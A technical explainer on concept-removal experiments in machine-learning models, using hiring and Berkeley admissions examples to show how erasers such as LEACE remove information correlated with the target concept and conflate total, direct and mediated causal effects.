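# Correlated Concepts and Total versus Direct Effects in Concept-Removal Experiments

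## What removing a concept from a model is meant to show

Concept removal, also called concept erasure, is a family of methods for changing the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that classifiers can no longer use them to predict a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Developers use it to keep a model from basing decisions on that property. Researchers also use it to test whether a model relies on a concept. They remove the concept, run the model again, and treat a change in its output as evidence that the model had been relying on it. But removing one concept can also remove information about others correlated with it. Most nurses are women, so removing gender tends to remove some of the information about who is a nurse, and the output may change only because that information is missing.

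### Representation, head and probe

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score short biographies of applicants for a nursing post. The model's encoder turns each biography into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, called the *representation*. The model's *head* then turns the representation into a score, in the simplest case by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. A *concept* is any property of the biography that a person can name, such as the applicant's gender or profession.

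Several concept-removal experiments use the 397,340 biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from the web for *Bias in Bios*, with online recruiting in mind. The biographies cover 28 occupations, and pronouns indicate each subject's gender. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which states the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a neural network could still often guess the subject's gender after they had deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs" from the text. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, it was right 68.2% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. The words it weighted most heavily included "husband" and "mother". Because so much of the wording carries information about gender, many researchers prefer to remove gender from the model's representation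 of the text.

To find out whether gender is in the representation, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read gender from the vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the head uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this gap arises because researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe plays no part in the model's own prediction. If one number in the representation recorded gender, another recorded nursing experience, and the head gave the gender number a weight of zero, a probe would read gender perfectly even though gender would have no effect on any score.

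Trained models seem to encode information that is of little use for their task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, on data in which men and women did so equally often. The author's gender by itself did not help with the prediction, yet a classifier could recover it from the trained network's representation with 60.1% accuracy. Belinkov also describes a more extreme test by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who gave every training example the same value of a linguistic property, so that encoding it was of no use for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

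### The removal argument

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property for a task by removing that property. They reasoned that if the model uses the property, removing it should make the model worse at the task.

1. The operation removes the target concept, gender, from the representation.
2. It removes nothing else that matters to the output.
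3. The output changes.
4. Therefore the model relied on gender.

The experimenter observes a change after removing the concept and infers that the model used it. The conditional only supports inferring change from use, so this inference also requires that nothing else could have produced the change. Premise 2 supplies that assumption and is the subject of this report.

It is also the hardest premise to check. An experimenter can test premise 1 by training a fresh probe on the edited representation and seeing whether it predicts the concept better than chance, and can observe premise 3 directly. But checking that the edit removed "nothing else that matters" would require testing for every other concept in the text, including those for which nobody has labels. Elazar and colleagues raised this problem in the same paper, asking whether their operation also removes properties that merely correlate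 with the target.

In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that unchanged performance after a concept is removed does not establish that the model ignores the concept, because a redundant copy of the information or another route through the network may preserve the behaviour.

### How researchers remove a concept

Most removal methods aim for *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representation better than a constant guess. The methods differ in how much they change the representation to achieve this.

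*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear probe to predict gender, then removes the direction the probe used from the representation by projection. It repeats this with a new probe on what is left until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on biographies encoded by the language model BERT.

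Mean projection removes a two-valued concept in one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the average representation of each gender and remove the direction that joins the two averages. On word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15. They recommend the method for experiments on model behaviour because losing other information could mislead the experimenter.

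*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieves linear guardedness while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The method remains a common choice. For example, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) uses it as its main eraser.

Adversarial training instead changes the encoder. It trains the encoder and a probe together, but reverses the sign of the probe's gradient before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the probe less accurate while still performing the main task. Elazar and Goldberg found that this removal can be incomplete. In one run, the accuracy of the built-in probe for an author's race had fallen to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the finished representations. The method is also poorly suited to the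 removal argument because it retrains the encoder, while the experimenter wants to learn about the original model.

The projection methods' guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after INLP was applied to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. This matters little for a linear head applied directly to the edited representation, because such a head can't use information that a linear probe can't detect. If there are nonlinear layers between the edited representation and the head, premise 1 is in doubt as well.

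The result also depends a good deal on whether experimenters freeze the head (leave it unchanged after the removal) or refit it (train it again on the edited representations). *LEACE* reports a test on the biographies that measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession. Removal cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Refitting the head recovered some of the accuracy, but the gap rose again to 0.158. A refitted head is a new decision rule that may have learned to use substitutes for gender, so the frozen head is the relevant one for testing whether the *existing* model relied on gender.

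The same paper contains a measured example of how much a violation of premise 2 can distort the answer. The target concept is part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the language model is LLaMA 7B, and the measure is prediction error in bits per byte of text. The intact model's error was 0.69, and deleting randomly chosen directions left it unchanged. Removing part of speech at every layer raised the error to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older projection method that also achieves linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The paper attributes the difference to collateral damage, and notes that an experimenter with only SAL would have overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech. The LEACE figure could be inflated too, though presumably by less. LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes the target, but the smallest edit that removes gender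 may still remove some of profession.

### Causal graphs, interventions, confounders and mediators

Profession can correlate with gender for more than one reason, and the reason affects what an experimenter should hold fixed. A *causal graph* distinguishes these reasons. Each variable is a point, and an arrow between two points means that the first directly affects the second. In the hiring case, there is an arrow from gender to profession, because people steer girls and boys towards different careers, and an arrow from profession to the score, because nursing experience raises it. Profession is then a *mediator*, a variable through which gender affects the score. The removal experiment is meant to test whether there is also an arrow directly from gender to the score.

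Two concepts can also be correlated when neither affects the other. Suppose the biographies come in equal numbers from two websites. On the first, 80% of the subjects are women, and 70% of each gender are nurses. On the second, 20% are women, and 10% of each gender are nurses. In the pooled data, 58% of the women are nurses but only 22% of the men. The website is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes gender and profession correlate.

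An *intervention* tells these situations apart. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as replacing the mechanism that normally sets a variable with a constant, while all the other mechanisms stay as they were. The usual notation is the *do-operator* of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: do(gender = woman) means that someone has set gender to "woman" from outside, which is different from picking out the biographies that happen to be about women. In the two-website example,

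P(nurse | gender = woman) = 0.58, but P(nurse | do(gender = woman)) = 0.40,

and the second figure is the same for men, since changing a person's gender there does nothing to their profession. If gender did steer people into careers, the intervention would shift the share of nurses as well.

An eraser such as INLP or LEACE uses representations and gender labels, not a causal graph. Given the same data, it performs the same operation whether gender affects careers or the two only share a cause. Deleting gender from a representation also differs from do(gender = man), which would replace the old value with a specific one. De-Arteaga and colleagues came closer to that intervention when they removed first names from biographies and swapped the other explicit gender words for their opposites. They found that between 4.6% and 12.2% of the occupation predictions changed, depending on the type of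 classifier. They were careful to distinguish what a classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, which they measured, from what it would predict if the *person* were of the other gender. Nobody can answer the second question without also changing everything else that correlates with gender.

### Judging whether a model discriminates

Suppose an auditor removes gender from the hospital's model and the scores of female applicants fall. The head may have been adding points for being a woman, so that a man and a woman with identical careers received different scores. Or it may have been adding points for nursing experience, as it should, and the removal made nurses harder to distinguish from other applicants. In the second case, an auditor who reported gender bias would be reporting a fault that the experiment had produced, and a hospital that installed the "debiased"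 version would mostly get a model that is worse at recognising nurses.

An effect that passes through profession can also be unfair. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set. One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse, and De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to indirect discrimination, in which a decision compounds an earlier injustice. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed such gaps but did not close them. One possible reason they give is that men and women may have different specialisms within an occupation.

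An auditor who sees 71% against 54.5% therefore has at least two hypotheses to separate. The classifier may respond to gender itself, or it may respond to specialisms that are more common among men. The remedies differ, and in many legal systems so do the rules that apply. The auditor can remove gender and check whether the gap closes, but if the removal also strips out the specialism, the gap can close under either hypothesis.

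## Total, direct and mediated effects of a concept

The auditor's two hypotheses about the surgeons concern different causal effects. If the classifier responds to gender itself, gender has a *direct effect* on its output. If gender affects which specialisms people enter and the classifier responds to those, gender has an *indirect effect*, also called a mediated effect. The *total effect* includes both. The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and cancel, so a classifier that treats men and women very differently can still give them the same average score.

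### Two scorers with known effects

In a simplified version of the hospital's model, every effect can be calculated exactly. Gender G is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and profession P is +1 for a nurse and −1 for anyone else. Half of the applicants are women, half are nurses, and G and P agree for 80% of applicants, so 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The average of P is therefore 0.6 among women (0.8 − 0.2) and −0.6 among men. The covariance of G and P, which here is the average of their product, is also 0.6.

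Two causal explanations fit these figures equally well. Gender may influence profession, so that the same applicant would have had an 80% chance of being a nurse as a woman and a 20% chance as a man. Or a common cause may link the two, as the websites did in the earlier example, in which case changing an applicant's gender would not change the profession.

The total effect of gender on the score Y is

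total effect = E[Y | do(G = +1)] − E[Y | do(G = −1)],

where E stands for the average over applicants. It is the change in the average score if someone switched every applicant from man to woman and let all the consequences follow, careers included. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), calls this the easiest effect to interpret and estimate. An experimenter measures it by assigning a treatment at random and comparing the outcomes.

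Scorer 1 outputs P. It gives nurses a high score and ignores gender. If gender influences profession, the average score is 0.6 when everyone is a woman and −0.6 when everyone is a man, so the total effect is 1.2. If a common cause links gender and profession, the total effect is 0. But someone who simply compares the scores of the women and the men in the data sees the same gap in both cases:

gap = E[Y | G = +1] − E[Y | G = −1] = 1.2.

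*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits such a gap into the total effect and a *spurious* effect, the part that comes from common causes. Scorer 1's gap is entirely total effect in the first story and entirely spurious in the second, and an analyst couldn't determine which story is true from applicant records of this kind, however many there were. Published decompositions also depend on the causal story assumed. For example, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gender gap in low income to a direct effect, and states that this holds under its assumed causal graph.

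To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter sets profession as well as gender. The *controlled direct effect* with profession held at p is

CDE(p) = E[Y | do(G = +1, P = p)] − E[Y | do(G = −1, P = p)].

For scorer 1 this is 0 at both values of p. It is also 0 under both stories, because an intervention that sets profession overrides whatever normally determines it. (This presupposes that someone can vary gender while profession stays fixed, which is disputed.)

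Scorer 2 outputs P − 0.6G. A male nurse gets 1.6 and a female nurse 0.4. Among other applicants, a man gets −0.4 and a woman −1.6. The controlled direct effect is −1.2 at both values of p, so a woman scores 1.2 points lower than a man with the same value of P. Yet the average score is 0 for both genders, because this penalty exactly offsets women's advantage from being nurses more often. A developer who adjusted scorer 1 until men and women had equal averages could easily end up with this rule.

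If gender influences profession, scorer 2's total effect is also 0, because switching an applicant from man to woman adds 1.2 on average through profession and subtracts 1.2 directly. If gender and profession instead share a common cause, only the direct effect remains, so the total effect is −1.2. Pearl takes a medical example of effects with opposite signs from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. The total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship.

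| | Scorer 1: P | Scorer 2: P − 0.6G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect of gender | 0 | −1.2 |
| Total effect if gender influences profession | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total effect under a common cause | 0 | −1.2 |
| Gap between women and men | 1.2 | 0 |

A removal experiment is supposed to recover the top row, but removing gender with LEACE changes scorer 1's output and not scorer 2's.

### When the effect of gender depends on profession

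Scorers 1 and 2 are linear, so the direct effect of gender is the same whichever value the experimenter holds profession at. This is not true of an *interaction scorer*, which outputs 1 for female nurses and 0 for everyone else. With profession held at nurse, switching from man to woman raises the score from 0 to 1, so CDE(+1) = 1. With profession held at non-nurse, the score is 0 for both men and women, so CDE(−1) = 0. The direct effect of gender on this scorer is therefore undefined until the auditor specifies a value for profession.

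One remedy is to hold each applicant's profession at the value it would naturally have taken. Robins and Greenland, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), introduced this idea in epidemiology, and Pearl later gave the resulting quantities their usual names. Write P₋ for the profession that an applicant would have had as a man, P₊ for the one that the same applicant would have had as a woman, and Y(g, p) for the score when gender is g and profession is p. Then

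natural direct effect = E[Y(+1, P₋)] − E[Y(−1, P₋)],

natural indirect effect = E[Y(−1, P₊)] − E[Y(−1, P₋)].

The natural direct effect is the change in score when everyone's gender is changed from man to woman but each person keeps the job he would have had as a man. The natural indirect effect is the change in score when everyone is still scored as a man but is given the job he would have had as a woman.

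Suppose that gender influences profession. The interaction scorer's average is 0.8 if everyone is a woman and 0 if everyone is a man, so the total effect is 0.8. The natural direct effect is 0.2, because only 20% of the applicants would be nurses as men, and only for them does the switch make a difference. It is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each profession would be among men:

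0.2 × CDE(+1) + 0.8 × CDE(−1) = 0.2.

The remaining 0.6 runs through profession, in the sense that it appears only when the applicants also change jobs. But Pearl's natural indirect effect is 0 here, since the scorer gives a man nothing for being a nurse. The 0.6 is a slightly different quantity, which Robins and Greenland called the *total indirect effect*. It changes the jobs of applicants who are already women in the eyes of the scorer:

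E[Y(+1, P₊)] − E[Y(+1, P₋)] = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Richardson and Rotnitzky explain in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014) that the total effect is always the sum of this quantity and the natural direct effect, which Robins and Greenland called the pure direct effect. Pearl's theorem expresses the same total as the natural direct effect of going from man to woman minus the natural indirect effect of going from woman to man, here 0.2 − (−0.6). In linear models, reversing the direction only changes the sign of the indirect effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects of going from man to woman add up to the total effect.

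There is an equally legitimate split in which the direct part is 0.8 and the indirect part is 0. It results from changing the applicants' jobs first and their gender second. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use a finer breakdown that shows where the disagreement comes from. It divides the total effect into four parts, and for the interaction scorer these come to:

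- 0 for the controlled direct effect with the mediator absent, since gender does nothing for non-nurses;
- 0.2 for *reference interaction*, from applicants who would be nurses even as men;
- 0.6 for *mediated interaction*, from applicants who are nurses only because they are women, and whom the scorer rewards only because they are women;
- 0 for the pure indirect effect, since being a nurse does nothing for a man.

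The disputed 0.6 requires both the arrow from gender to profession and the arrow from gender to the score. One of Ikram and VanderWeele's medical examples has the same structure. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because the damage heals once the reflux stops. Saying that this effect runs through the damage instead of coming from the reflux would be misleading, as would saying that the 0.6 runs through profession instead of coming from gender.

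Natural effects are also harder to measure than controlled ones. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without further assumptions. That would require knowing how a treated person would have fared with the mediator at its untreated level, and nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Pearl's formula avoids this problem by assuming, roughly, that the value the mediator would take under one treatment is unrelated to how the person would respond under the other. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomised experiment could test this "cross-world" assumption, even in principle.

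This problem does not arise for the scorers because their output depends only on G and P. An auditor can look up Y(+1, +1) and otherwise needs only the share of nurses under each gender. A real model reads a whole biography, and applicants who would have become nurses as either gender may write differently from the others. If the model responds to that difference, the assumption matters again, even though the auditor can run the model on any text.

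### Which effect to ask for

A lawyer and a policy-maker may well want different numbers from the same model. Pearl notes that in hiring disputes the law is concerned with the direct effect. He quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". Scorer 1 passes this test and scorer 2 fails it, even though scorer 1 gives men and women very different average scores and scorer 2 gives them identical ones.

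The total effect measures how a person's prospects depend on gender once gender has had time to affect their education and career. Pearl considers a rule that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender, in a world where nothing else in the application reveals it. Any preference that remained would be a natural indirect effect, which a policy-maker could estimate to predict what the rule would achieve.

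This is close to what a developer hopes concept removal will achieve, but "blind to gender" can be ambiguous, as it is for the interaction scorer. If the scorer treated every applicant as a man, everyone would get 0 and the gap would disappear. If it treated every applicant as a woman, every nurse would get 1 and the gap would be 0.6.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university decided on 12,763 applications and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that 277 fewer women got in than if men and women had been admitted at the same rate. When they looked for the departments responsible, they found four that had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of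 26 women, and six that had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

This was because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added up the results. The university had admitted 60 more women than that total.

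Department plays the same role here as profession in the hospital example. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write out the corresponding effects, which are a controlled direct effect of sex for each department and a natural direct effect. For the natural direct effect, Pearl imagined that all the female candidates kept their choice of department but changed the sex on their application form.

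*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reproduces the counts for the six largest departments. These are enough to calculate the natural direct effect, provided that no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the decision. Together, the departments admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 30.2% of the women would have been admitted. On this calculation, the direct effect is almost zero, and nearly all of the 14-point gap is mediated by the choice of department.

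The result is different if the calculation starts from the men. If each department had admitted its male applicants at the rate for its female applicants, the men's admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.6%, a direct effect of about 7 points in favour of women. Most of the difference comes from the largest department, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. A much larger share of the men than of the women applied to that department. So where the mediator is held matters in practice, and a single average can conceal this. Bhadane and colleagues note that the natural direct effect can also be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. They therefore call the process fair only if sex makes no difference in any department.

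Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole", but they thought that upbringing and education had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. In causal terms, they found little sign of a direct effect against women but thought that the total effect was real. A university that wanted to act on this would have little reason to retrain its committees but good reason to look at how schools teach girls mathematics, one of the causes Bickel and colleagues discuss.

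The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something else affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. Suppose people weak in mathematics tend to avoid engineering, and women are also discouraged from applying. The women who apply anyway will then tend to be stronger than the men, so equal admission rates would hide discrimination against them. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that male and female applicants were equally qualified, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the data contain no measure of qualification.

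Bhadane and colleagues propose a test that allows for such a hidden factor. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, then for each department two numbers can add up to at most 1. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all female applicants, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the two shares who applied there and were rejected.

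For the six largest departments the highest such sum is about 0.32, so the data are compatible with no direct effect. But this is weak evidence of fairness, because applicants were spread so widely over the six departments that the sums would have stayed below 1 even if every department had admitted all of its men and none of its women. The hidden factor would then have to be very strange, but we could not rule it out from the admissions records alone. An auditor of a model is in a much better position because she can choose the inputs herself instead of relying on whoever happened to apply.

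### Effects between concepts and effects between components

Interpretability researchers also use the terms "total effect" and "direct effect", but usually for effects between parts of a neural network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network itself as the causal graph. The variables are the outputs of its layers, and a mediator is a later layer that processes an earlier layer's output.

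McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain player plays. They replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on a different prompt, then measured the change in the *logit* (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the word that the model had ranked first. The total effect is the change when all later layers respond to the replacement, and the direct effect is the change when those layers are held at their original values.

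For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one *attention layer* (a layer that moves information between positions in the text), a later attention layer often contributed more to the favoured word. Some late layers that normally lower that word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues call the compensation by attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and use "self-repair" as the more general term.

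The arithmetic resembles that of scorer 2, where an effect through a mediator offsets a direct one. But McGrath and colleagues' graph describes a network, which they know with certainty, down to the individual parameters, and can intervene on any part of. The other graph depends on whether gender influences profession, which is a fact about society that no experiment on the network can establish.

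In *CausaLM* (2021), Feder, Oved and colleagues similarly distinguish their work on how textual concepts affect a classifier's decisions from earlier work by Vig and colleagues on how information flows through a model's components. For a concept that is either present or absent, they adopt a measure called the *causal concept effect*, which compares the average output under do(concept present) with the average under do(concept absent).

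This has the form of a total effect, but their causal model also assumes that one can change a single concept without changing the others. No effect can then run through another concept, so the measure amounts to a direct effect, averaged over the other concepts as they occur in the data. Its size is 0 for scorer 1, 1.2 for scorer 2 and 0.5 for the interaction scorer (half of the applicants are nurses), even if gender influences profession. In that case, the total effect defined by this section's first formula is different for all three scorers.

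A single removal experiment can be described in terms of components or in terms of concepts. If a researcher removes gender from the output of a middle layer and lets the rest of the network run, the change in the final output is a total effect in terms of components, even if gender has only a direct effect in terms of concepts.

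## Why removing a concept also removes what correlates with it

A linear eraser such as LEACE starts from the covariance between the representation and the gender labels. In the hiring example, this covariance comes partly from gender itself and partly from profession, and the eraser removes both parts. That is why removing gender changes scorer 1 but not scorer 2.

### Why linear guardedness means zero covariance

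Suppose the hospital's encoder simply outputs the pair (G, P). The average representation is (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men. A linear probe can use the difference between these averages to predict gender. *LEACE* proves that a linear probe can use only such a difference, so a representation linearly guards gender exactly when the two averages are equal.

Equal averages are enough because a probe is trained to minimise a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is convex in the probe's output. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over all women is therefore at least as large as the loss on the women's average representation, and the same is true of men. If the two average representations are equal, the probe gives them the same output, so it can't achieve a lower loss than a probe that gives everyone one constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along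 the line between them to the best constant probe lowers its loss.

Equal averages for women and men also mean zero covariance with G. Since G is +1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half, the covariance of any number with G is half the difference between the two averages. For the representation (G, P), the covariance with G is (1, 0.6).

The guarantee applies only to the loss. A linear rule can have a higher loss than a constant guess and still classify more people correctly.

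### LEACE step by step

An affine eraser multiplies the representation by a matrix A and adds a constant. This also multiplies the covariance with G by A, so the result linearly guards gender if and only if A sends (1, 0.6) to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE uses the one that moves the representations least:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation, which is zero in the example, and W and Q come from the first two of three steps.

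1. *Whiten.* The matrix W rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. It turns (G, P) into approximately (1.19G − 0.40P, 1.19P − 0.40G).
2. *Project.* The covariance of the whitened data with G is (0.95, 0.32), a vector of length 1. Q picks out the part of each whitened vector that lies in this direction. Its size works out as exactly G, because the P terms cancel.
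3. *Unwhiten and subtract.* The inverse of W turns G × (0.95, 0.32) back into G × (1, 0.6). Subtracting this from (G, P) leaves (0, P − 0.6G).

The subtracted 0.6G is the best linear prediction of profession from gender. More generally, LEACE subtracts from every number in the representation the part that a linear regression on gender would predict. (If no linear probe can read gender perfectly from the representation, the regression uses the best linear estimate of gender instead.)

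Mean projection removes the direction (1, 0.6) by orthogonal projection, without whitening first, and gives about (0.26G − 0.44P, 0.74P − 0.44G). The average squared distance from the original is 1.53, compared with 1.36 for LEACE. In both results, each coordinate is a multiple of P − 0.6G. The same is true for any other affine eraser that guards gender in this example, because each row of A must be perpendicular to (1, 0.6). The erasers differ only in which multiple of P − 0.6G they put in each coordinate.

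Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear heads refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. The choice of projection does matter when the head is frozen, and they choose one that preserves a second concept's covariance with the representation.

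Iterative methods can also remove many more directions than guardedness requires. *LEACE* repeats an experiment by Elazar and colleagues that removes part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. With 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The iterative method INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. The largest effect on BERT's predictions came at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher's conclusion about where the model uses part of speech would depend on the method.

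### What removal does to the two scorers

Scorer 1 uses the second number of the representation, which was P. After LEACE, that number is P − 0.6G, so removing gender from scorer 1 has turned it into scorer 2. Two people with the same profession but different genders now get scores 1.2 apart, although they got the same score before.

If the hospital interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it interviews every nurse before the removal. After the removal, it interviews only the male nurses, who score 1.6. The female nurses, who make up four fifths of all nurses, score 0.4 and get no interview. The average scores of men and women are now equal, as guardedness requires, but their chances of an interview can still differ.

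Scorer 2 outputs P − 0.6G, and with its head frozen, LEACE leaves that output exactly unchanged. The same is true for mean projection and any other projection that deletes only the direction (1, 0.6). These projections subtract only multiples of (1, 0.6), and scorer 2's weights, −0.6 and 1, give those multiples a score of zero.

So an auditor who uses LEACE finds that scorer 1's output changes by 0.6 for every applicant, down for women and up for men, and that scorer 2's output does not change. The auditor has to halve the direct effects before comparing them with these figures, because an effect compares a woman with a man, while removal moves each of them to a point in between. The correct answers are then 0 for scorer 1 and 0.6 for scorer 2.

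### Why a better linear eraser would not help

Simple algebra shows that no linear eraser can avoid this.

*If profession covaries with gender, a linear head cannot recover profession exactly from any linearly guarded representation.* Suppose one could, so that P = w·X′ + b for a guarded representation X′, with weights w and constant b. Then Cov(P, G) = w·Cov(X′, G) = 0, because guardedness makes the covariance between X′ and G zero. This contradicts the actual value of Cov(P, G), which is 0.6.

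*If G is balanced, a removal that leaves the score uncorrelated with G must move the score by at least |Cov(score, G)| on average.* Write S for the score before the removal and S′ for the score after it. G is always +1 or −1, so multiplying by it does not change the size of anything, and

E|S′ − S| ≥ |E[(S′ − S)G]| = |Cov(S′, G) − Cov(S, G)| = |Cov(S, G)|.

The last quantity is half the observed gap between women and men. For scorer 1 the gap is 1.2, so any removal method has to change the score by at least 0.6 on average. LEACE and mean projection both achieve this minimum. Mean projection changes the score by 0.71 for the 80% of applicants whose gender and profession agree and by 0.18 for the rest, which averages 0.6. If only 30% of the applicants were women, a similar argument would give a minimum of 30% of the gap.

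*Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives the penalty for women. Suppose a linear score is on average d points higher for nurses than for other applicants, among both men and women, and the share of nurses is higher among women by β. On a guarded representation, men and women must have the same average score, so a woman's expected score must be βd points lower than that of a man in the same profession to offset the larger share of nurses among women. In the running example, β is 0.6 and d is 2, which gives the 1.2-point penalty that LEACE introduced into scorer 1. A refitted linear head is subject to the same constraint. It can avoid the penalty only if it stops separating nurses from other applicants or separates them differently for men and women.

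The paper tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung), and the concept to remove is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Accuracy here is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a pneumothorax above a random image without one. LEACE lowered the accuracy of a refitted linear classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. When treated and untreated cases were each compared with images showing neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, accuracy was 0.063 higher for treated cases before the removal and 0.194 lower after it. The same reversal occurred in the nursing example, where women were more likely to be nurses but female nurses ended up with lower scores than male ones.

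The damage is much smaller when the correlation is weak. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, the part of the loss that comes from comparing faces with different values of the removed attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it was 0.031 to 0.039. A formula based on measurements taken before the removal explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs, so an experimenter can estimate this part of the loss in advance.

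In the biographies experiment, removal made the classifier fairer, at least on one measure. As the first section described, LEACE reduced the gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's true professions. The correlation between a profession's share of women and its gap also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392, but it stayed positive, so the classifier still tended to favour whichever gender was more common in a profession. The improvement may have occurred because the original classifier leaned towards stereotypes. In the running example, a scorer that outputs P + 0.8G would become P − 0.6G, and the gap between a man and a woman in the same profession would shrink from 1.6 to 1.2. However, each score would change by 1.4, which is a poor estimate of the direct effect of 0.8.

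### Why removal does not measure the total effect either

Removing gender also removes whatever follows from it, but the resulting change can be smaller than the total effect. For any linear score aP + bG, LEACE produces an average change of |b + 0.6a|. If gender influences profession and nothing else links them, the total effect is 2b + 1.2a, which is exactly twice that size.

But if a common cause links gender and profession, the total effect is only 2b. LEACE still gives |b + 0.6a|, because it uses only the representations and the gender labels, which are the same in both cases. For scorer 1, LEACE gives 0.6 whether the total effect is 1.2 or 0, and for scorer 2 it gives 0 whether the total effect is 0 or −1.2.

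In this example, LEACE therefore measures half the observed gap between women and men. An auditor could have calculated that from the scores without examining the model's internals. The extra 0.6a is omitted-variable bias, the error that results when a regression of the score on gender leaves out profession.

### Deleting only the gender coordinate

In this small example, the right answer is easy to get by replacing (G, P) with (0, P). Scorer 1 then doesn't change, and scorer 2 becomes P, a change of 0.6 for every applicant.

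| | Scorer 1: P | Scorer 2: P − 0.6G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the size of the direct effect | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average change after LEACE | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average change after mean projection | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average change after deleting only G | 0 | 0.6 |

But this representation does not linearly guard gender. A probe that predicts "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everyone else is 80% accurate. An experimenter who follows the usual procedure would see this accuracy, conclude that the removal had failed, and remove more.

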